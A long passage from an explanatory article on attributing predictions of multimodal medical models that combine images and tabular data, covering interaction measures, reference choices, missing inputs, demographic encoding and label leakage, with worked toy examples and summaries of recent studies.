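Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, avoided this ambiguity. They predicted survival for 575 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from microscope slides of the tumour and the activity of 12,778 genes, in effect a very wide table row. They explained the logarithm of the predicted risk, because converting the logarithm to the risk itself would turn sums into products and create interactions the network had not learned.

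One encoder turned the slides into 2,048 numbers and another did the same for the genes. Four fusion designs then combined the two lists:

| Fusion | C-index | Slides | Genes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, then several layers | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplication | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Gating | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

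The formula printed by Swift and colleagues would give the disagreement model only 33%, but they report 99.7% on artificial data of that kind, so their software evidently uses the original definition.

The three more accurate designs had no more interaction than plain concatenation. Swift and colleagues conclude that the gains came from extracting better signals from each input and adding them. They also describe an inverse relationship between accuracy and interaction, but four designs are too few to establish one. Ordering four designs at random would produce a correlation as strong as theirs (0.80 in size), positive or negative, a third of the time.

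The design is built on multiplication but is 96% additive, possibly because patients' values differ from the average by only a small fraction of that average. Suppose the network multiplies two numbers that are both 10 on average, and a patient has 11 for each. The product rises from 100 to 121. Raising either number alone adds 10, so the separate effects account for 20 of the 21 points and the interaction for only 1, or about 5%. A fusion design that can represent interactions may therefore produce very little interaction in practice.

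The study cannot establish whether slides and genes carry independent information about survival. Swift and colleagues note that their encoders were trained separately, which may have removed interactions before the fusion step. They also had no outside group of patients on which to repeat the analysis. The percentages also depend on what replaces a missing input.

The share varies widely between patients. With concatenation, its mean was 4.8% and its standard deviation 4.65 percentage points, mostly due to variation between patients. Patients with above-median shares had a median survival of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the others. Swift and colleagues warn against treating this as a fact about the disease, since the share and the predicted risk come from the same model. But it suggests the interaction is larger for patients with a poor prognosis, whose predictions may need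 the most careful explanation.

### A third display

If a score is additive, there is no interaction for separate explanations to miss. Neither the heat map, in units of score, nor the bars for the table depend on the other input, and together they add up to the full difference in score. Swift and colleagues draw this conclusion for glioma models, but a low average share of interaction does not establish it for every patient. The four model runs in the interaction formula can check it for one patient at a time.

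If the score is not additive, the heat map and the bar chart need a third display. The simplest is a bar for the interaction, which Wenderoth and colleagues' software draws next to one bar for each modality. For the classifier in the worked example, the bars would be 2 for the image, 1 for the table and 1 for the two together. The heat map could then show 1.5 for the border and 0.5 for the ruler, computed with age at its reference value, and no point of the score would be counted twice.

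To see which part of the image interacts with a column, which a single bar does not show, we can compute the heat map twice, once with the patient's value in that column and once with the reference value, and subtract the second map from the first without scaling either. For age in the worked classifier, the difference is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 at the border and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 at the ruler. This takes only one extra map per column, but the result holds only with the other columns at this patient's values.

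### Maps of pairs and what they cost

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) averages over many such contexts. It divides an image into patches and a text into words or word fragments, then estimates the interaction of every patch with every word. For each pair, it hides a random selection of the other patches and words and applies the interaction formula, then repeats this with different selections. The estimates form a grid with one row per patch and one column per word. Selecting a word gives a heat map in which red patches raise the score more when that word is present and blue patches raise it less. If a table replaced the text, each column of the grid would represent a column of the table.

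Wang and Wang applied this to a model that diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from a photograph of the face and a written question. For a correctly diagnosed patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the strongest positive interactions were around the eyebrows, eyes and upper lip, where the syndrome has typical signs. Positive interactions made up 54% of the total interaction strength for this patient and 46% for a misdiagnosed patient. A difference this small between two patients is weak evidence that the share of positive interactions reveals errors. A question also differs from a table column because it determines what the model has to answer. Some interaction between the question and the face is therefore unavoidable, whereas a column such as age can affect a diagnosis by itself.

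The main obstacle is computation. The number of model runs grows with the product of the numbers of patches, words and random selections. On a laptop, one explanation for 49 patches and a short question took 17.5 seconds with 32 selections and 70 seconds with 128. A retinal model like that of Xu and colleagues, with about 96 regions and 16 columns, would have about 1,536 region-column pairs. At 32 selections per pair, that is roughly 49,000 runs, compared with about 3,000 for the region Shapley values.

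Including pairs within the image raises the count much further. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, count 25,425 pairs for a model with 196 patches and 30 pieces of text, of which 5,880 join a patch to a piece of text. Because the model encodes the image and the text separately and then only compares the two vectors, they get a million combinations from 2,000 encoder runs, on 1,000 partly hidden images and 1,000 partly hidden texts. The same method should save computation for image-and-table models with separate encoders and a small head, but it would not for designs in which the table adjusts the image encoder.

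Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether maps of pairs reveal something that ordinary attributions miss. They joined four photographs of different objects into one image and named between one and four of the objects in the text. A good explanation should link each name to its own object. Random explanations score 0.25 on this test. Shapley values scored 0.70 with one object named but only 0.37 with all four, while an interaction method scored 0.83 with one and 0.86 with four. The test favours interaction methods because a single attribution per patch cannot show which word the patch belongs to. A heat map beside a bar chart has the same limitation, since it doesn't show which table feature goes with which part of the image.

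It is less certain that the pairs with the highest interaction scores matter most to a model's performance. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) considered only the top 10% of features in each modality to keep the computation manageable. They hid 5% of the possible pairs, chosen either at random or by interaction score. For classifying screenshots of phone apps, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.4% with random pairs hidden and to 48.0% with high-scoring pairs hidden. For detecting hate speech in tweets with pictures, both choices lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 68.0%. Kim and colleagues used only four random contexts per pair, so noise in the scores may explain why the ranking made no difference for the tweets.

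## What stands in for a removed or missing input

An attribution measures the difference between a patient and a reference, so changing the reference can change the explanation of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey sum up its role with the question "Compared to what?" Common references are zero, an average, a sample of training cases, or one designed for the type of input, such as a blurred photograph.

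In the worked classifier, the irregular border has a Shapley value of 2.0, the ruler 0.5 and age 1.5 when the reference is all zeros. If the reference for age is instead a population in which half the people are over 60, the starting score rises from −2 to −1.5. Age then adds 0.5 if it comes before the border and 1.0 if it comes after, so its attribution falls to 0.75. The border's attribution rises to 2.25 because half of the reference population is already over 60, and an irregular border counts for more at that age.

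Both sets of numbers are for the same model and patient. The first explains why the patient scores higher than a younger person with an unremarkable photograph, and the second explains why the patient scores higher than a person of typical age with an unremarkable photograph.

### Choosing a reference image

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, compared references for Integrated Gradients on three kinds of medical image. One was manometry, a recording of pressure along the oesophagus. For each reference, they measured how much of the attribution fell outside the region that a mask marked as diseased:

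| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy of the image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average healthy image | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| 50 training images, results averaged | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Generated healthy version of the image | 75% | 85% | 60% |

None of the simpler references was best for all three. A black reference did well on brain scans, possibly because the area around the brain is already black and so gets no attribution.

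*GANMEX* (2020) notes that a blurred copy of the image keeps the broad pattern of light and dark but removes fine detail, which biases the heat map towards that detail. It also notes that an average image often resembles a uniform one, because objects are in different places in different photographs.

Other patients' images are realistic references, but interpolating between two patients' scans produces mixtures of two anatomies. The reference image may also show the same disease, which removes part of the difference between the two scans. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of microscope slides, therefore takes its reference patches from slides of the opposite class. It does not use the dataset average because it tends to favour the most common class.

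The generated healthy version had the least attribution outside the mask in all three datasets, but the test is biased towards it. Agreement with a mask measures plausibility, and a reference that differs from the image mainly in the diseased region leaves little to attribute elsewhere. If an image generator gave our patient's lesion a regular border but kept the ruler, the ruler would be the same in both images, so its attribution would be 0 even though it adds half a point to the score. This reference is suitable for finding which signs of disease raised the score, but it can hide the model's reliance on anything the generator leaves unchanged.

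### When black looks like a finding

Black can be a particularly poor reference for a mole. A dark lesion barely differs from a black reference, so its pixels get almost no attribution. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) rejected black for their skin-cancer classifier because it is strongly associated with melanoma.

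Suppose that darker pixels raise the melanoma score, with an average gradient of −0.05 per unit of brightness, and that a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.1 and healthy skin has 0.7. With a black reference, the lesion pixel gets an attribution of 0.1 × −0.05 = −0.005, and a skin pixel with the same gradient gets −0.035. With healthy skin as the reference, the lesion pixel gets −0.6 × −0.05 = +0.03. The black reference makes the lesion look like weak evidence against melanoma because even a dark lesion is paler than black. According to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), researchers commonly keep only absolute values, which would hide this change of sign.

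Geiger and colleagues describe the same problem in diseases in which something is missing. In manometry, low values can mean that the oesophagus has failed to contract. A reference of zeros then matches the disease, so the attribution vanishes where it should be largest.

A black patch can also create a false finding. Suppose a patient over 60 has a regular border and a ruler in the photograph, and the score is −0.5. A researcher covers the ruler with a black square, and the image encoder encodes the square's edge as an irregular border. *R* falls to 0 but *L* rises to 1, so the score rises to 1.5. Occlusion then gives the ruler an attribution of −2, although its real effect is +0.5.

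In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) observed this kind of error in ordinary photographs. When they blacked out random squares covering half of each image, a convolutional network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze" and "crossword puzzle". They also ran LIME with eight fill colours for the hidden parts. The regions ranked highest with one colour matched those ranked highest with another hardly better than randomly chosen regions would.

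One solution is to use a vision transformer and leave out the hidden patches instead of painting over them. A transformer can still go wrong if it receives blacked-out patches. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that their transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across scans, the shift towards "healthy" persisted even when the researchers did not black out the central patches, which were the most likely to contain a tumour.

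Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that its prediction for a partly hidden image matches its prediction for the full one. On brain scans, this improved the rankings from both LIME and SHAP in a test of whether the top-ranked regions were enough to preserve the prediction. Filling the hidden regions with average pixel values gave inconsistent results.

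The correction adjusts the model towards its original answer even when the hidden patches contain the tumour. "Healthy" would then be a reasonable answer, so pushing the score back towards "tumour" could understate how much the tumour mattered. The resulting attributions also describe the adjusted model, which may not be the one in use.

### Zero, mean and sampled column values

Zero may be an impossible value for a column, or it may be one of the categories. An age of 0 describes a newborn. If a table codes men as 0 and women as 1, a zero reference gives every man an attribution of 0 for sex, however the model uses that column.

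The classifier in the worked example has the same asymmetry. A patient who is not over 60 always gets an age attribution of 0 when the reference is zero. If the reference is the half-and-half population instead, such a patient with an irregular border gets −0.75, which correctly shows that being younger lowers the score relative to the population.

Replacing a removed or missing value with the column's mean avoids impossible extremes, but the mean may be a value that no one has. For example, if sex is coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, and 41% of the people are women, the mean is 0.41. Sampling real values from the column avoids this problem, though the combinations can still be unrealistic when columns are correlated.

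Filling in the mean can also give a different result from averaging over a sample. If we set our patient's age to the population mean of 0.5, the score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. If we average the probabilities for ages of 0 and 1, we get (0.50 + 0.88)/2 = 0.69. The two methods give the same score because the toy score is linear in age, but most networks' scores are not linear in their inputs.

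*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) tested several references with four attribution methods on tabular data. The choice of reference could dramatically affect how well the attributions separated useful features from others, and some references rarely worked well.

### Different references for the image and the table

Studies that explain both inputs often use different kinds of reference for the image and the table. Xu and colleagues compared retinal photographs with blurred or average images, but replaced table columns with values from training patients. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the image reference is a photograph with its detail removed, while the table reference is data from another real patient.

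Such a mismatch can distort the balance between image and table even in a joint calculation. The next table gives Shapley values for our patient, calculated with two references for each input. In the "typical" references, half of the people have each feature, and the features are independent.

| Image reference | Age reference | Border | Ruler | Age | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No border irregularity or ruler | Not over 60 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62.5% |
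| No border irregularity or ruler | Typical | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 79% |
| Typical | Not over 60 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 42% |
| Typical | Typical | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 61% |

The image's share ranges from 42% to 79%, depending on the references. The input with the emptier reference gets a larger share because its features are further from their reference values. When both references are of the same kind, the image's share is about 61–63%. These figures are close partly by chance, since a typical photograph could differ from an empty one by more or less than a typical age differs from 0.

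Matching is harder with real data because there is no agreed way to decide which blurred photograph is equivalent to an average age. The simplest matched reference is another patient's complete record, including both the photograph and the table row. Both references are then realistic, but the calculation still mixes the two patients' data when it adds features one at a time.

### A check on the glioma model

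References also affect measurements of the interaction between inputs. In the study of brain-tumour survival, Swift and colleagues replaced the missing slides or genes in their cross-attention model in three ways:

| Replacement | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Average values | 3.03% |
| Shuffled values | 3.51% |
| Zeros | 12.13% |

Replacing inputs with zeros made the interaction look four times as large. Swift and colleagues explain that zeros take the inputs outside the range of realistic data, and they advise readers to check high interaction figures in other studies for the same problem.

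Their explanation is plausible, but a zero reference can increase the measured interaction even in a model that behaves sensibly on every input. In the earlier example of a score that multiplies two numbers, the patient's values of 11 and 11 gave only 1 point of interaction when measured from averages of 10. Measured from zeros, all 121 points are interaction, because the product stays at 0 until both numbers are restored.

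The 3% figure therefore also depends on the reference. It describes how patients differ from the average patient. The agreement between averages and shuffled values supports the figure only for comparisons of that kind. In the worked classifier, changing the age reference from "not over 60" to the half-and-half population reduces the interaction from 1 point to 0.5.

### When nobody measured the input

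In these examples the researcher removed an input whose value was known, but in a hospital the value may be missing from the start. Suppose our patient's age is missing from the record and the software fills in 0.5. The score is now 1, and the attributions against a zero reference are 1.75 for the border, 0.5 for the ruler and 0.75 for age. The chart therefore shows a bar for age even though the patient's age is unknown.

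The bar accurately describes the model, because filling in 0 instead would lower the score to 0. But a reader will naturally take the bar as evidence about the patient.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, an October 2026 study by Firuz Kamalov, measured how often this happens. Its model predicts whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. It uses six groups of data: MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for a protein linked to the disease), proteins in the spinal fluid, a risk gene, cognitive tests and demographics. The MRI data are measurements of brain thickness and volume, not pixels, so the study doesn't test heat maps or missing photographs.

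All 307 participants had complete data, and 91 of them developed the disease. Kamalov hid every possible combination of the first four groups, 15 in all, then restored the real values to see how the predictions changed. The study calls the share of total absolute attribution that goes to absent groups "phantom attribution". It compares five ways of handling the gaps, each with two references:

| What replaces an absent group | Phantom attribution, mean reference | Phantom attribution, background sample |
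|---|---|---|
| Column averages | 0% | 17.8% |
| Twenty sets of values estimated from the patient's other data | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| A placeholder learned in training | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Nothing, so the model processes fewer groups | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| Column averages plus a flag for "missing" | 11.8% | 11.7% |

With the background sample, absent groups received about 12% to 23% of the attribution. The share grew with the number of absent groups, reaching 28% to 45% when all four were absent. Amyloid PET received the most. The AUC was only slightly lower with missing data (0.88 to 0.90) than with complete data (about 0.91).

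The 0% in the first row comes from the reference. Kamalov had planned to use a reference in which every group takes its average value. If the software also fills gaps with averages, the substitute matches the reference, so a missing group gets no attribution, however the model works. A second reference, drawn from a background sample of training participants, removed this match and raised the figure to 17.8%. Kamalov concludes that phantom attribution cannot be interpreted without knowing the reference, and recommends the background sample.

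The paper's account of the method is not entirely consistent, because it also says that a group left out of a Shapley calculation takes the gap-filling method's own substitute. If that substitute is fixed, every absent group would get a Shapley value of exactly 0. The published figures make sense only if left-out groups took their values from the two references instead.

Kamalov expected almost no phantom attribution when the model received a placeholder or nothing, but found more. The paper's explanation is that a missing test can itself be informative, since doctors and patients do not skip tests at random. But these models learned from complete records in which the software hid groups at random, so a missing group should have carried little information about a patient. Correlation between the groups may be a better explanation. Without a PET scan, a good model can partly infer the scan's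 likely result from poor memory scores, whereas the background sample supplies PET results from unrelated people. The difference between the predictions made in these two ways is attributed to the absent scan.

### Errors in written explanations

Kamalov then gave the attributions to three small open-weight Qwen2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which together wrote 51,200 short reports for doctors about 40 of the participants. When the prompt did not mention that data were missing, the open-weight models acknowledged an absent group in 48% of cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 90%. Naming the absent groups in the prompt raised the open-weight figure to 88%. The share of claims that cited absent data as evidence also fell, from 2.1% to 0.1%.

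The models were much worse at saying whether a missing test would change the prediction. The study checked these statements by restoring the real result and counting a change of at least 0.10 in the probability:

| Prompt | Correct, open-weight models | Correct, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of missing data | 39% | 17% |
| Absent groups named | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| Template plus checking and revision | 69% | 99.9% |

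The open-weight models usually answered that the test would change the prediction, while Sonnet 5.5 usually answered that it would not. Neither answer had a sound basis, because an attribution table doesn't show how a missing result would affect the prediction. The software could check because it had the hidden result. For a patient who never had the test, it could only try a range of possible results.

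Some errors were unrelated to missing data. A doctor confirmed annotations of 50 reports from the open-weight models, and 27 of those reports got the direction of an effect wrong or misstated a fact about the patient. The open-weight models also wrongly described a group as unavailable in 3% of reports on patients with complete data. The template eliminated this error.

Kamalov reports that each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds of citing absent data, but one unit is the whole range from 0% to 100%. A rise of 10 percentage points would increase the odds by only about 7%, so the prompt affected this error far more than the gap-filling method did.

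### What can reduce the problem

In Kamalov's study, a flag for missing data had the lowest phantom attribution and the highest AUC, although the differences in AUC were within the margin of error. With a flag, a chart can also show "PET not done" separately from the PET result. But a model trained on real hospital records may learn to use the flag as a predictor. If doctors order the scan mainly when they suspect disease, the flag indicates which patients they were worried about.

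Another option is to use the same value for the reference and the substitute, which guarantees an empty bar. If age is unknown and both values are 0.5, age gets an attribution of 0 in the worked classifier. The chart no longer shows a guess as evidence, but it also doesn't show that the prediction depends on that guess. Reporting the possible results solves this problem. The patient's score would be 0 if they were not over 60 and 2 if they were, so the probability of melanoma lies between 0.50 and 0.88. A doctor can see from this range that the patient's age is worth finding out.

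When the inputs are known, calculating the attributions with several references shows which conclusions depend on the choice of reference. In the table of four reference pairs, the border always contributes at least four times as much as the ruler. But it contributes more than age in three rows and less in the other, so a claim that the border mattered more than age has to specify the reference.

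This check is useful only if the references differ in kind. Xu and colleagues got similar column rankings from two background groups, but both groups came from the same training population. The agreement shows that the sample was large enough for a stable ranking, but not that another population would give the same one. For the photographs, they also compared blurred references with average ones and report that changing the reference can alter the heat map.

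## When the image already contains what the table says

A classifier that takes a chest X-ray and a table row can use the patient's sex even when the bar for sex is close to zero. The short bar may well mean that the output hardly depends on the sex column, but in many medical images a network can also detect sex from the pixels.

Images can reveal age and race as well as sex. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a network's features predicted all three more accurately than three experienced radiologists could on 480 chest X-rays. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) found that the same attributes can be predicted from brain scans mainly because of anatomy and only secondarily because of scanner settings. Standardising the scanners would therefore leave most of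 the information in place.

### Three models that agree on every patient

We can see how this affects an explanation by removing the joint term from the worked classifier. Suppose sun damage around the lesion reveals whether the patient is over 60 and always agrees with the table. Let *A* be the value in the age column and *G* the age signal in the photograph, both equal to 1 for patients over 60. The score is −2 + 1.5*L* + 0.5*R* plus an age term, which is *A* in the column model, *G* in the image model, and the larger of the two in the redundant model.

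*A* and *G* are equal for every real patient, so the three models give every patient the same score and are equally accurate. For a patient over 60, with 0 as the reference for both signals, the explanations are:

| | Column model | Image model | Redundant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score if only *A* becomes 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in score if only *G* becomes 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in score if both become 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
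| Shapley value of *A* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of *G* | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An analyst who removed one signal at a time from the redundant model would conclude that the model doesn't use age at all. Shapley values avoid this mistake because they average over both orders. Whichever signal comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages one half. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to two identical AI models, each of which gets half the credit although the other could replace it. *MinShap* (2026) similarly points out that a feature in a dataset can get a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once the other features are known.

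However, equal Shapley values don't show that the signals are redundant. A model that added the average of *A* and *G* to its score would also give each a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing either one would lower the score by 0.5. The interaction formula distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant model and 0 for the averaging model.

The usual bar chart holds the photograph fixed, which makes the redundant model harder to recognise. For a patient over 60, *G* keeps the age term at 1 whatever the column contains, so the bar for age is 0. For a younger patient, *G* is 0 and the age term depends only on the column. If half of the background patients are over 60, the younger patient's bar is −0.5. Charts from older patients alone would therefore not show that the model relies on the column.

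Conditional filling cannot distinguish the three models because it splits the credit equally between *A* and *G* in all of them, as it did with the age and retirement columns. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* warns that two fairness audits of the same model can therefore disagree about a protected column, depending on whether they include a feature that duplicates it. Independent filling can distinguish the models, but only by pairing an older patient's photograph with a younger patient's record.

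### Encoded and used

A network encodes an attribute if another model can predict the attribute from the network's internal numbers. It uses the attribute if changing that information would change its output. The column model's image encoder could register sun damage perfectly while its head gives the resulting numbers no weight. The image features would then encode age, but the model would get age only from the column. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) and *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) both warn against inferring that a model uses an attribute because it encodes it.

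Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, measured how well linear probes could read three attributes from the features of chest X-ray encoders. The encoders received only the images, which came from 15,000 patients. The AUCs were:

| Encoder | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

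DINOv2 learned from everyday photographs, so an encoder doesn't need medical training to pick up a patient's sex.

Askari and Golnari then tested whether patients with strongly encoded attributes were more vulnerable to a privacy attack that tries to discover whose images were in the training data. For each set-up, they trained 200 classifiers on the encoder's features, each with a random half of the patients. They compared each patient's scores from classifiers trained on that patient with scores from classifiers that were not. All 72 associations between encoding and vulnerability were statistically equivalent to zero, with correlations no larger than 0.035. On a second dataset, some networks showed a weak association for age, but patients whose age was more strongly encoded were less vulnerable. Vulnerability depended much more on the classifier's size and how long it was trained.

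An attribute can therefore be easy to read from a network's features without making a patient easier to identify. The classifiers may still use the attribute for diagnosis, because vulnerability to the attack is a different outcome. Another of Askari and Golnari's experiments suggests that they did use some of this information. Askari and Golnari removed the information about age, race and sex that a linear model can read from the features, then retrained the classifiers. Vulnerability hardly changed, but one difference in diagnostic errors shrank. The original classifiers wrongly called sick patients healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group. After the removal, this gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO.

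Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared encoding and use directly. They took 230,697 chest X-rays and 24 patient attributes, removed one attribute at a time from the features of six encoders, and retrained a classifier for each of ten findings. Three of the attributes show the contrast:

| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the features | Average loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
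|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended least on the attribute that was easiest to read. The strength of the association between each attribute and each finding in the hospital's data explained about half of the variation in these losses. Among the yes-or-no attributes, how strongly each one was encoded explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation.

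Even when the loss is small, the model may work better for some groups than for others. In Kim and colleagues' study, diagnostic AUC differed by about 0.07 between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups, and removing race from the features left that gap almost unchanged. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in how findings appear and how common they are in each group. Their results don't necessarily conflict with the narrower age gap in Askari and Golnari's study, which counted errors at a fixed cutoff instead of comparing AUCs.

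### Traces of the camera

Encoders also register details that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) showed that encoders for everyday photographs carry traces of file compression, resizing and the make of camera. They argue that these traces are useful in training because different subjects tend to be photographed with different settings. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

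Stojnić and colleagues recompressed a large set of training photographs with 22 settings, assigning one setting to each class of object and varying the fraction of images that followed the assignment. As the link between class and compression became stronger, a probe could predict the compression setting more accurately from the trained network, and compression interfered more with recognising the object. They measured this interference separately, by checking how much accuracy changed when a test image shared its compression with images of the right class or of the wrong classes.

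The difference between encoding information and using it is especially clear across a network's layers. In a network trained on the original photographs, the compression setting became easier to read up to the third of five blocks of layers, then harder to read in the deeper ones as the network discarded part of that information. When the training data linked compression strongly to the classes, the setting remained readable through the last block.

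X-rays carry similar traces, although these experiments did not involve medical images. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), a model identified which scanner took a hip X-ray, with an AUC of 1.00. A feature attribution of zero for a "scanner" column would therefore be weak evidence that a model ignores the scanner.

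### Columns that nearly state the answer

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a long bar. Suppose a dermatologist examines each photograph in the worked classifier's data and records in the table whether the border is irregular. If the model takes *L* from this column instead of the pixels, every score stays the same, but the border's Shapley value of 2.0 moves from the image to the table. The image's share falls from 62.5% to 12.5%. The photograph then appears almost useless, even though the dermatologist got the table's most important value by looking at it.

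In *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs*, Farazi and Bithi (2026) found that a public dataset of 1,493 X-rays had table columns that people had filled in from the images. The task was to distinguish between fractures near either end of a bone, old fractures and bones without a fracture. The columns included the width of the bone, the size of the fracture gap, whether the gap was visible, and the radiologist's main observation.

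The radiologist's observation had an association of 0.770 with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match), compared with 0.113 for bone type and 0.062 for age. Farazi and Bithi excluded the columns taken from the X-ray and kept age, sex, bone type and side of the body, because a clinic could know these before anyone interprets the image. This is a sensible rule for any model meant to help with that interpretation.

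In Alzheimer's research, the problem can come from how the diagnosis is defined. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Nicolae and Mocanu, 2026) points out that doctors in the ADNI study used cognitive tests, including the Mini-Mental State Examination, to assign diagnoses. A model that receives the test scores can partly reconstruct the rule behind the labels. A long bar for such a score in an attribution chart is therefore weak evidence about the biology of the disease, as Brima and colleagues concede about the most important column in their own model.

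Nicolae and Mocanu's model classified 58.7% of patients correctly from the scan alone, 73.0% with brain volumes added and 87.3% with cognitive scores added as well. Because of leakage, they treat the 87.3% as an upper limit, not as evidence of better image analysis. Unlike the cognitive scores, the volumes were not part of the diagnostic rule, but they were measured from brain scans, so they overlap with the image. Part of the gain from adding them may come from information the image encoder failed to extract.

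A column that reveals the correct label may also cause the image encoder to learn less. During training, Nicolae and Mocanu pulled each patient's image vector towards that patient's table vector, then tested a classifier that used only the image vector. It distinguished mild impairment from normal cognition in 73.8% of cases when the table contained brain volumes, but in only 52.4% when it contained cognitive scores, which is close to guessing. They attribute this to the cognitive scores nearly solving the task, so that training did little to make the encoder learn the signs of brain shrinkage. The difference is nine of 42 test scans, from one run of each model, so the experiment needs repeating.

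If this explanation is correct, a long bar for a cognitive score and a weak contribution from the scan may reflect which columns were chosen more than how useful scans are. Nicolae and Mocanu recommend reporting the image-only result for each group of columns. Cognitive scores can still be legitimate inputs for a model in clinical use, where the aim is the best diagnosis from all available data.

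### Changing the column and the image together

The simplest test is to change the column and leave the image alone. Farazi and Bithi did this on their fracture data and measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every class equally. Replacing each bone type with a wrong one lowered macro-F1 from 0.601 to 0.568, so the model used the column even though the bone is visible in the X-ray. Deleting all the columns lowered it to 0.573, but shuffling them between patients lowered it more, to 0.545, so some of the harm from shuffling came from misleading information and not just from the loss of correct information.

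Such a drop shows that a model uses a column, but without a drop, the model could still have been getting the type of bone from the image. To test whether a model uses the information at all, the analyst has to change the column and the image together. In the three toy models, setting *A* and *G* to 0 together always lowers an older patient's score by 1. Changing each one separately as well shows whether the model uses the column, the image or both.

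Nobody can set *G* directly in a real photograph. An image generator could make the skin look younger, but it might also smooth the lesion's border. The toy score would then fall by 2.5 instead of 1, and the analyst would mistake the border's effect for an effect of age. Using a younger patient's real photograph avoids artificial edits but changes everything else in the picture too.

### Matching the patients

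Another approach is to leave the images unedited and change which patients are in the test. If every patient with the disease has a healthy counterpart of the same age and sex, a model can't use age or sex to tell the two apart, whether that information comes from the table or the image.

Badgeley and colleagues applied this to an image-only model for hip fractures, using features from a network trained on everyday photographs. They compared 207 X-rays showing fractures with increasingly similar X-rays without one:

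| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing. Most of its apparent performance had come from differences between the patients and between the circumstances in which staff took the X-rays. But when Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's fracture model, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although that dataset had fewer variables to match.

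Matching works only for variables that someone has recorded, and each additional variable makes suitable pairs harder to find. A fall in AUC doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since closely matched patients may be harder to tell apart for medical reasons. Because the test measures accuracy over a group, it doesn't show what determined any one patient's prediction.

### Removing the attribute from the image features

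An analyst can also predict the column from the image features and then remove whatever made the prediction possible. For age, the simplest version subtracts the average feature vector of younger patients from that of older patients. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction *d*. Each patient's feature vector *x* then becomes

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*

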